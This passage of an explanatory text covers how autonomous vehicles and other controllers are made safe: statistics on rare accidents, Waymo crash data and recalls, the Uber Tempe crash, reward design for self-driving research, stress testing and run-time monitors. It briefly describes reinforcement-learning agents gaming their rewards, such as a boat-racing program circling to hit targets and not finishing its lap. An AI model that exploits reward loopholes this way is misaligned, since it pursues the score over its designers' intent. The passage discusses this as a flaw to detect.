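For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true probability were higher than this, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5 percent. Statisticians call this 95 percent upper bound the rule of three. After a million clean hours, the bound is three accidents per million hours, or an expected cost of 30 an hour. The record is compatible with any cost from 0 to 30, so we can't tell from it whether the precaution is worth 5.

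*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the same rule for medical trials in which no patient had a suspected side effect. After such a trial of 1,500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. It also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects.

Engineers usually have reasons besides a system's driving record to think it is safe. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety specialists, therefore examines how much accident-free driving adds to that confidence. Suppose engineers think the accident rate is either one in a million hours or one in 100 million, with equal probability. A million hours without an accident lowers the probability of the worse rate from 50 to 27 percent. If they had initially given the worse rate a probability of 10 percent, the same record would lower it to 4 percent. Two teams with the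 same record can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the system is safe enough.

### The pressure to lower a large penalty

Suppose the designers correctly set the penalty for an accident at 10 million, and the controller takes the precaution. Once accidents stop, users no longer see evidence that the precaution is needed, and notice only that the controller is slow and seems overly cautious.

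An engineer responds by lowering the penalty to 1 million. The calculated loss from accidents falls to 1 an hour, and the controller drops the precaution. A trial of 10,000 hours has a 99 percent chance of passing without an accident, in which case it shows a saving of 50,000. But the expected loss from accidents over those hours is 100,000, so the trial will almost certainly support a change that does more harm than good.

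Engineers faced a similar trade-off over the TCAS height limits. Users who complain about a timid controller may be right, since too much caution can also cause accidents. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes that involved Waymo's driverless taxis and either injured someone or set off an airbag. Other drivers caused most of them. When the taxis did make mistakes, they were almost always too cautious, for example by stopping in a freeway lane.

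### The curse of rarity

A controller that learns from examples has the same problem. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts a neural network's parameters in the direction that most improves its results. The program estimates this direction, called the gradient, by averaging over many examples. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that nearly all driving data add noise to this average and very little information about safety, because nothing dangerous happens in them.

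Suppose a network has one parameter, and each ordinary example pushes it up or down by 1 at random, so these pushes cancel out on average. One example in a million is a near-crash, which always pushes the parameter up by 1. The true gradient, meaning the average push, is 0.000001. Averaging over n examples leaves a random error of about 1/√n, so it takes a trillion examples to make the error as small as the gradient. If the engineers could identify the ordinary examples and count their pushes as zero, a million examples would be enough.

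Liu and Feng prove a general version of this. If ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, and the individual contributions of critical examples are about as large as those of the others, ignoring the ordinary examples divides the variance by at least 1/ρ, where ρ is the share of critical examples. This factor is ten times larger for events that are ten times rarer. Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity because they measure rarity in powers of ten.

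It is hard to decide which examples are critical. Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, points out that the network needs near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as crashes. Even a recording of a crash may consist mostly of uneventful driving. The engineers in the example still have to collect about a million examples to get one near-crash.

Rarity affects other parts of the car's software too. In object-recognition data, ordinary cases can outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. A small error in predicting a pedestrian's path can make the car brake unnecessarily or fail to brake. As a car gets safer, it meets fewer dangerous situations to learn from.

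The problem may still be solvable. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, and suggest that models with broad general knowledge might also need fewer examples of danger. Their preprint described self-driving cars as significantly less safe than human drivers. Data from driverless taxis have since contradicted this, at least for the more common kinds of crash in the places where the taxis operate.

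### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They used US rates for human drivers in 2013:

| What the test should show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
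| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human one, if it is really 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row uses the rule of three, which divides 3 by the human rate. The second row requires 96 deaths for a 20 percent margin of error, because the relative margin for a count of x events is about 1.96/√x. The third row allows a 20 percent chance that the test misses the improvement. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. This fleet would need 12.5, 400 and about 500 years to complete the three tests for deaths. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show before release that the cars were safe.

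Companies released the cars anyway, and the mileage followed. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas through June 2026. Quartz (2026) gives a figure of over 220 million through March, so the fleet now drives about 50 million miles every three months. Waymo compares its crashes with those of average human drivers on similar streets in the same places. Its published percentages and differences imply roughly these counts:

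| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 percent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 percent |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 percent |

Three crashes is a small count, but even the top of the 95 percent confidence interval, about nine crashes, would be 85 percent below the human figure. Waymo calculated these results itself, using crash reports that US regulators require and methods from peer-reviewed papers. Understanding AI found the crashes it reviewed consistent with the results. Waymo has driven enough miles to establish that its injury crash rates are lower than those of human drivers on these streets.

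Waymo's data can't yet establish a lower death rate. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison, so it doesn't report deaths separately. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, including deaths that other drivers cause. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports one such crash in August, after Waymo's data end. The 275 million also comes from a national death rate that includes freeways and country roads, so the number for city streets may differ.

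Demonstrating a large improvement would take much less driving than demonstrating the 20 percent improvement in the table. If Waymo's true death rate were 80 percent below the national rate, about 580 million miles of driving would give at least an 80 percent chance of showing that Waymo's rate is lower. At the present pace, the fleet will reach that distance in about a year and a half.

Some of Waymo's other comparisons are also inconclusive. The fleet had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13, a difference that could be due to chance. The results exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and the cities where it now operates get little or no snow. The results also combine every version of the software, so they are weaker evidence about the latest one.

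### Searching for failures in simulation

Engineers can simulate a rare event instead of waiting for it to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But crashes that people had can't include any that only an automated car would have.

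Importance sampling makes rare events more common in a simulation and then corrects for the change. Suppose a pedestrian runs into the road in one of every million encounters. Engineers can make this happen in one of every ten simulated encounters and give each such case a weight of 0.00001. If the car hits 20 people in 1,000 simulated encounters, its estimated risk is 20 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one collision in 5 million encounters. An ordinary simulation would need about 5 million encounters to produce one collision.

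*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates how often a measure of safety, such as the shortest time to a collision, falls below a chosen limit in standard traffic.

The answer depends on the assumed frequency of the event. If pedestrians actually run out once in 100,000 encounters, the risk is ten times higher. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) note in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* that driving data often contain only typical behaviour. They estimate the missing probabilities from a theory of how people make imperfect decisions, so the accuracy of their estimates depends on that theory.

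Importance sampling also becomes unreliable in complicated scenes, because the weights for different features multiply. Suppose each feature's weights have an average square of 1.5, where 1 would mean no change from ordinary sampling. The average square of the combined weight is then about 58 for ten independent features and about 640 million for fifty. A few runs with very large weights dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng say that many existing methods can therefore handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

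Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system could fail. Lee (2018) treats this search as a Markov decision process in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. A second program chooses disturbances, such as sensor errors, to try to make the controller fail. At each step, its reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely path to failure has the highest total reward. For example, a failure caused by three disturbances with a probability of 1 in 10 each (1 in 1,000 together) scores higher than one caused by two disturbances with a probability of 1 in 100 each (1 in 10,000 together).

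Lee tried adaptive stress testing on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. Lee also describes a version that finds cases where one system fails and another doesn't. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out the problem for ACAS X, where a failure is a near-collision. The simulator is too complicated to control directly, so the search program chooses the starting numbers for the simulator's random number generators.

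A path to failure helps an engineer fix the system, but it doesn't give the overall failure rate. A search that finds no failures may have missed some. Both methods can find only failures that the simulator can represent. The pilots in the 2013 ACAS X model always obeyed, so no search of that model could find a collision caused by a pilot who froze. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and left more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians for later work.

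### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

Designers can also change the objective to give more weight to bad outcomes. For example, they can minimise conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1 percent. Suppose the precaution from the first example now costs 20 an hour. It prevents accidents with an expected cost of only 10 an hour, so a controller that minimises average cost will not take it.

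Without the precaution, the worst 1 percent of hours include all the accidents, and the other hours cost nothing. The average cost of that 1 percent is

0.000001 × 10,000,000 / 0.01 = 1,000

The precaution makes every hour cost 20, so a controller that minimises conditional value at risk will take it, and would do so at any cost up to 1,000 an hour. If the designers choose the worst 5 percent instead, that limit drops to 200. Choosing the percentage is therefore another way to set the accident's cost, and somebody still has to judge how much caution is worthwhile.

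This objective doesn't help if the accident is missing from the data. If engineers estimate it from a million hours without an accident, the average loss in the worst 1 percent is still zero. They have to get the accident's probability and the size of the loss from another source, such as a simulation or expert opinion.

### Using limits instead of prices

A hard constraint forbids an outcome or an action outright, so nobody has to decide how large its penalty should be. This is attractive when the outcome is a death, and it also prevents an engineer from gradually lowering a penalty because users complain.

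But, as with Auto GCAS, designers can't demand zero risk. They can limit the probability of a collision to, say, one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, confirming from experience alone that a car meets this limit would take about 3 billion hours of driving without a collision. Engineers can sometimes prove that a controller stays within a limit, but Liu and Feng note that these proofs depend on assumptions about the car and its surroundings, which are hard to check for every rare event.

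Constraints can also conflict. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* gives the example of a car that can escape an out-of-control truck behind it only by running a red light. If the designers have forbidden both collisions and running red lights, the car has no permitted action. They could rank avoiding collisions strictly above stopping at red lights, but then even a tiny reduction in collision risk would justify running any number of red lights. To avoid that, they again have to weigh one harm against the other by deciding how much collision risk justifies running a red light.

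### Rare events and unanticipated states

A tyre bursting at high speed is rare, but engineers know what it is, so they can simulate it, estimate how often it happens, and assign it a penalty or a constraint. An unanticipated state, as with the families fleeing storms, may be much more common, but nobody has described it. Importance sampling requires someone to choose which events to make more frequent. Adaptive stress testing can combine disturbances in unexpected ways, but only disturbances already in the simulator. Conditional value at risk can't include an outcome that nobody has listed, and engineers can't write a constraint without specifying what it forbids.

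Crash statistics from real roads include crashes whose causes nobody foresaw. Waymo's total can therefore show that crashes from all causes together have been rare so far on the streets where its cars drive. But a crash has to happen before anyone can count it, and the total can't show what the next unforeseen cause will be.

In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate how often something new will turn up. It divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 40 kinds of incident have each occurred just once over a million hours, the chance of a new kind in the next hour is about 40 in a million. Designers can use this estimate to judge how incomplete their list of states is, but they can't use it to work out which states to add or what reward to give them.

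## Road driving: several aims in an open environment

Road traffic keeps producing situations that nobody listed in advance, and a driverless car has to weigh more aims than an aircraft's collision avoidance system. The car should avoid hitting anything, reach its destination, give passengers a smooth ride and obey the law. These aims often conflict, so designers have to decide how much of one to give up for another.

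### How a planner scores possible paths

A motion planner is the software that chooses a car's path. In a common design, it generates many possible paths for the next few seconds, predicts what other road users will do, and scores each path. The car starts along the path with the best score, and the planner, like the insulin programs, soon plans again with new readings.

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane. The car can wait, squeeze past inside the lane, or cross a solid centre line to leave more room. With invented numbers, the planner might predict this:

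| | Collisions per million attempts | Delay in seconds | Discomfort | Lines crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past | 500 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The designers choose weights that combine each row into one total penalty, and changing the weights can change the car's path even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose the weights are 100,000 for a collision, 1 for a second of delay, 2 for a unit of discomfort and 10 for a crossed line. The total is then 30.1 for waiting, 54 for squeezing past and 16 for crossing the line, so the car crosses the line. If the designers raise the weight for a crossed line to 30, the total for that path rises to 36 and the car waits. If they instead lower the weight for a collision to 10,000, squeezing past has the lowest total, 9, and the car squeezes past.

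### The crash rate that a reward accepts

Nobody can easily tell from a list of weights how much danger they allow. A simple calculation helps. Suppose a controller earns 1 for each kilometre and loses 100 for each crash, while standing still earns nothing. If it crashes c times per kilometre, driving earns

1 − 100c

per kilometre on average. This is positive whenever c is below 0.01, so the controller prefers driving to standing still at any crash rate below one per 100 kilometres. American drivers in 2013 had about one reported crash per 850,000 kilometres. A designer who wants the car to stay parked unless it can match them needs a penalty of about 850,000, not 100.

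*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of test to published research. The researchers reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving programs and examined ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could compare a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score. This happens when the crash penalty is small compared with the reward for progress. With a penalty of 3 in the example above, a car that crashes halfway through a ten-kilometre trip still earns 5 − 3 = 2.

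They also worked out the crash rate at which each reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked. If p is the share of trips that succeed at that point, and every failed trip ends in a crash halfway, the distance per crash is

(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

The fraction is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. With a reward of 1 per kilometre and a penalty of 100 per crash, a successful ten-kilometre trip scores 10 and a failed one scores −95. The total is zero at 9.5 successful trips per crash, which again gives 100 kilometres per crash.

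Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk American aged 16 or 17 crashes. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where crashes matter less, but that does not justify the other eight.

A beginner program crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. A researcher might defend a low penalty for this reason. Knox and colleagues accept that the problem can occur, but they suggest starting with a better policy, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the program improves. In the second approach, the low penalty is temporary and doesn't affect what the finished program aims for.

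These tests were two of their eight checks:

| Problem to look for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Rewards for a style of driving instead of its results | Clearly present in 13 of 19 papers |
| Trips ranked differently from how people would rank them | 7 of 9 preferred the crash to staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 |
| Loopholes that a trained program exploits | No blatant cases, though one racing car kept to the centre of the track |
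| Missing outcomes | Example: no term for passengers' experience |
| Outcomes counted twice | Example: penalties for both collisions and repair costs |
| Rewards tuned by trial and error | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 papers |

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" proposes eight checks for reward functions, treating a failure on any of the first four as a fault and a failure on any of the last four as a warning. The first check looks for rewards or penalties attached to a behaviour that is only sometimes desirable. One paper penalised lane changes, for example, which discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more space. A similar problem arose in a boat-racing game, where a boat rewarded for hitting targets circled to hit more of them instead of finishing its lap.

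Tuning a reward by trial and error can also hide faults. Researchers usually adjust the weights until one learning program behaves well after a certain amount of training, without knowing how the same weights will work with a different program, longer training or another town. Knox and colleagues accept changes to a reward when a test has taught its designers something about what they want.

Even progress is hard to define. If a car gets the same reward for each kilometre of the route, a service that always drops its passengers halfway scores as well as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Most commuters would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues suggest valuing every outcome in dollars, which removes the need for separate weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a detour that cuts the risk of a death by one in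 ten million would be worth $1.16. Other outcomes have no such official price, and breaking the law can lead to fines, hours in court or time in prison.

### Adding up aims, ranking them or learning them

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found similar weaknesses three years later. Most of the papers they reviewed added up the terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, which gives no aim priority over another. Others weighted the terms but set the weights by hand, without clear guidance on how to balance the aims.

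The reward terms were often crude. Many papers used the same penalty for every collision, whether a slow bump or hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some penalised hard braking to improve comfort, even though a car may have to brake hard to avoid a crash. A penalty for lost time can even favour crashing. If the penalty is 0.1 per second of waiting and 100 for a crash, which ends the trip, then a car stuck behind an obstacle receives a smaller total penalty for driving into it than for waiting more than 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

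Abouelazm and colleagues also complain that reward functions ignore context. A typical one rewards driving at the same target speed, often the speed limit, in heavy rain and sunshine. None of the papers they reviewed changed the reward to suit the context. Designers could write separate rewards for different situations, as those of ACAS X did for parallel runways, but a driverless car has no pilot to select the right one.

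Designers can also rank the aims, as they did for Auto GCAS. One paper in the review ranked correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort, in that order, but still needed a hand-tuned threshold for each. The review recommends Rulebooks instead. In this method, designers arrange rules in a partial order, so two rules can have equal rank or no fixed order, and the car picks the action that breaks the fewest important rules. Planners have used Rulebooks successfully with only a few critical rules. Designers still have to choose the order or learn it from data, and a wrong order can be as harmful as a wrong weight.

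Researchers can also learn weights, or whole reward functions, from recordings of good drivers. This takes a lot of computation and varied data. Knox and colleagues point out that nobody can fully check a learned reward without already knowing the right one. Their tests would still at least reveal a learned reward that scored a crash higher than staying parked.

Both reviews cover research prototypes rather than the cars now on the road, many of which learn much of their behaviour from human driving. According to Tesla's release notes, version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which reached customers in 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of code with a neural network trained on millions of video clips. In 2022, researchers at Waymo reported that a program trained to imitate human drivers failed less often in difficult situations when they also trained it with a simple reward that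 penalised collisions and leaving the road.

Companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to tell how much of a fleet's behaviour comes from reward terms that engineers wrote by hand. Driverless cars are therefore weaker evidence than they once seemed that designers can specify the value of every outcome. They still show that people can make judgments before the drive, but many of those judgments are implicit in the recorded drivers' choices, so an engineer may have no single weight to correct when the car makes a mistake.

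### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the following sequence:

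| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It predicted a bicycle directly in the car's path, with no room to steer around it, and began a one-second suppression of braking |
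| 0.2 | The suppression ended, an alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

The car's speed was 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions. It then treated her as a stationary object or, when a classification lasted, as a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the next lane. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers more than five metres in four seconds. This movement would have shown that she was crossing if the software had kept her earlier positions.

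The prediction failed largely because the designers had given pedestrians no goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a path from a person's movement if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one. Yet people at Uber knew about such crossings. They trained operators with motorised dummies that crossed outside crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians who did the same.

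The suppression of braking was a separate fault, in the payoffs. Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit, the software delayed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, to check the hazard or let her act. At 43 miles per hour, a car travels about 19 metres in that time. Uber's software could wait until it was too late to avoid the collision. Auto GCAS also waits to avoid false alarms, but it is designed to start its recovery while the aircraft can still miss the ground.

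After that second had passed, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would slow gradually, as if a crash at 39 miles per hour were no worse than one at 20. Abouelazm and colleagues found the same flaw in flat collision penalties.

The Volvo had its own emergency brake, but Uber's system switched it off because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The emergency brake avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

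The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and judged that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors, along with the woman's decision to cross where she did.

Uber later removed the suppression, kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and added crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour instead of 45, so this is weak evidence of how often the car would have braked unnecessarily at the old speed.

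### Stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

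Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars then wrongly classified themselves as blocking a school bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the penalty is 100 for blocking a bus and 50 for passing one illegally. The car would then drive on if it estimated more than a 50 percent chance that it was blocking the bus. If the old software typically estimated 10 percent, the car would have stayed put and nobody would have noticed that the penalties were wrong. If the new software estimated 70 percent, the car would have driven on. Waymo doesn't explain whether its cars use penalties like these, a ranking of rules, or priorities learned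 from data.

The predictions and the payoffs were both wrong here. The September release made the predictions worse, but the car should have stayed where it was even if it was in the bus's way. Waymo fixed the priority so that getting out of the way no longer came before waiting for the children. The old priority had not caused this problem before the release. As with the pilot model in ACAS X, a change to the predictions was a reason to check the payoffs again.

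Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November and decided in December to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's record of the recall lists 12 police citations and no collisions.

The problem continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 incidents. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (2025) quotes the district's complaint that five of them happened after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the updates. Some of the cars in those five incidents may not have had the new software yet, because the installation took until 17 November.

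That explanation can't apply to an incident on 12 January 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo taxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. On these preliminary facts, the main fault was in a prediction made by a person, since the car waited until it received a wrong answer about the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so a program that learned only from the drivers on that street would have learned to break the law.

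In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. The repair may still have helped, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the repair lasted nearly a year. For example, if there had been 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next twelve, 60 percent would have come after the repair even though the monthly rate had fallen by three-quarters. To judge the repair, NHTSA would need to compare how many buses the cars met in each period. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

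### Closed lanes and flooded roads

Waymo recalled its cars for two other problems in 2026. Both involved situations that its designers knew about, and the fleet's overall rate of injury crashes is well below that of human drivers.

In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones on a freeway. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the behaviour to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Giving too much priority to other hazards is a payoff fault, and failing to recognise the zone is a prediction fault. Waymo changed both parts and also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which helps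 even when the prediction is uncertain.

The flooding case began on 20 April, when an empty taxi met deep water on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Suppose the chance that the water was too deep was 20 percent, and the penalty was 1,000 for losing control and 20 for stopping. Continuing would then carry an average penalty of 200, ten times that of stopping. A car that continues must either estimate a much lower chance of danger or put too little weight on losing control. Waymo doesn't give the car's estimate, but since the car had already detected the hazard, the weight in its payoff seems more likely to be at fault.

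As a temporary measure, Waymo used weather-related restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely, without changing how the cars respond to water. The cars therefore face fewer situations in which they need the right reward, but this depends on someone predicting where the water will be. Waymo was still working on a permanent repair when it filed the report in May.

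## Detecting an unforeseen situation and falling back

The Waymo taxi that came to deep water in April 2026 detected the hazard, slowed down and kept going. To cope with a situation that its designers didn't prepare it for, a controller has to notice that something is wrong and have a safe action available. Engineers have good methods for this when they can describe the dangerous states in advance, but much weaker methods for noticing a situation that nobody described.

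### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance lets engineers use a controller that is too complicated to verify. This primary controller, which may be a neural network, proposes an action. A monitor checks whether the action would keep the system within verified limits. If it wouldn't, a simple backup controller takes over. Auto GCAS works this way, with the pilot as the primary controller.

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall, and the backup is to brake at 8 metres per second squared. The constraint is that the car must not touch the wall. A monitor that checked only this constraint would be useless, because a car one metre from the wall at 20 metres per second still satisfies it. The monitor therefore needs what Hobbs and colleagues call a safe set, a smaller set of states from which the backup can still prevent a violation. If d is the distance to the wall and v the speed, the car is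 in the safe set when

d ≥ v² / (2 × 8)

At 20 metres per second, this distance is 25 metres. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a basic switching rule, the Simplex filter. The monitor predicts the state one step ahead under the proposed action. If that state is in the safe set, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the backup acts.

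Suppose the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car is 27.5 metres from the wall, and the primary controller proposes to hold the car's speed. The monitor allows this because the next state, at 25.5 metres, is safe. Holding speed again would bring the car to 23.5 metres, too close to stop in time, so the backup brakes at 25.5 metres and the car stops half a metre from the wall.

Engineers have to prove that every state in the safe set satisfies the constraint, and that the backup keeps the system in that set from then on, using only the force the brakes can supply. Mathematicians call this second property forward invariance. The switch to the backup also has to come early enough, so the prediction must cover the time until the next check and any delay in the brakes.

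None of these proofs involves the primary controller, so engineers can replace it without repeating them. But the proofs depend on the model of the brakes. If ice halves the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car in the example hits the wall at 14 metres per second. Engineers can allow for ice by assuming the weaker braking, but the backup then takes control 50 metres from the wall even on dry days.

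The wall example uses a formula that engineers work out beforehand. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that checks based on such formulas need little computing, but they depend on the quality of the analysis behind them and can be too cautious. Some systems instead carry out the proof while they run. Others store a fixed region, typically an ellipsoid, that fits inside the true safe set. Checking whether a state is inside an ellipsoid is easy, but in a nonlinear system the ellipsoid can leave out many safe states, so the backup takes over unnecessarily.

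*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a related system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The system gradually blends the pilot's inputs with those of a backup controller instead of switching abruptly. In flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, it completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the safety limits. A system that failed one in five such tests would still pass all 14 about 4 percent of the time, so the flights can't establish a low failure rate. Confidence in a low rate has to come mostly from the proofs and their assumptions.

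Experiments sometimes leave the fallback untested. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) describes a learned controller that turned a small satellite, InnoCube, by commanding its reaction wheels once a second. If the satellite had exceeded its limits, an independent monitor would have stopped the controller, later cut power to the wheels, and left the satellite idle until an operator reset it. The monitor never intervened in the reported experiments, so they tested the controller but not the fallback.

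A takeover that prevents one kind of harm can also cause the task to fail. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a supervising program took control of a drone when a conflict with other traffic was developing, and later returned control. With an ordinary controller, these interruptions caused failure in about 47 percent of the missions that would otherwise have succeeded. Controllers designed to expect interruptions reduced this to between 24 and 38 percent.

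The monitor may also check too little. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that checking a vehicle's immediate safety wasn't enough to keep it on its mission when the high-level commands were faulty. For example, a car can keep a safe distance from everything around it while following an instruction to take the wrong exit.

### Noticing that an assumption has failed

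The monitor in the wall example works because engineers thought of walls. To detect situations that nobody thought of, they can compute a novelty score, which measures how different an input is from earlier ones. Suppose the bank compares each payment with the customer's usual ones. The motel payment's distance from home is 4 standard deviations from the average, and its time of day is 3. If the two measures are independent, a simple score is √(4² + 3²) = 5. The bank might flag any payment that scores above 4.

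This score is useful, but the bank can't decide from it alone whether to approve a payment. A thief who used the stolen card at the same motel at the same hour would also score 5. The bank should approve the family's payment and refuse the thief's, and to do that it needs the probability of fraud and the payoffs, including the harm of leaving a family without a room. A situation can also score low and still be dangerous. In the minibus with standing passengers, the road ahead looks ordinary, but hard braking does far more harm than the designers assumed.

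Designers also have to choose how many false alarms to accept. In 2018, Shiyu Liang and colleagues published ODIN, a novelty detector for image-recognition networks. In one test it wrongly flagged 5 percent of familiar images and missed 4.3 percent of unfamiliar ones. A simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate missed 34.7 percent. Detectors usually do worse when the unfamiliar images closely resemble the training images.

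Even a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would make a car undrivable, because with one check a second it would produce 180 false alarms an hour. If an unfamiliar situation arose once in 100 hours, the car would have 18,000 false alarms for each real one. Reducing false alarms to one an hour would require a much stricter threshold, which would miss more unfamiliar situations.

Another method is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their outputs. The networks tend to agree on inputs that resemble many training examples and to disagree on other inputs, where the training data did little to determine their outputs. But networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. Changes in a single program's output can be a warning too. In Tempe, Uber's software repeatedly reclassified the woman, and it could have been designed to slow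 the car when that happened.

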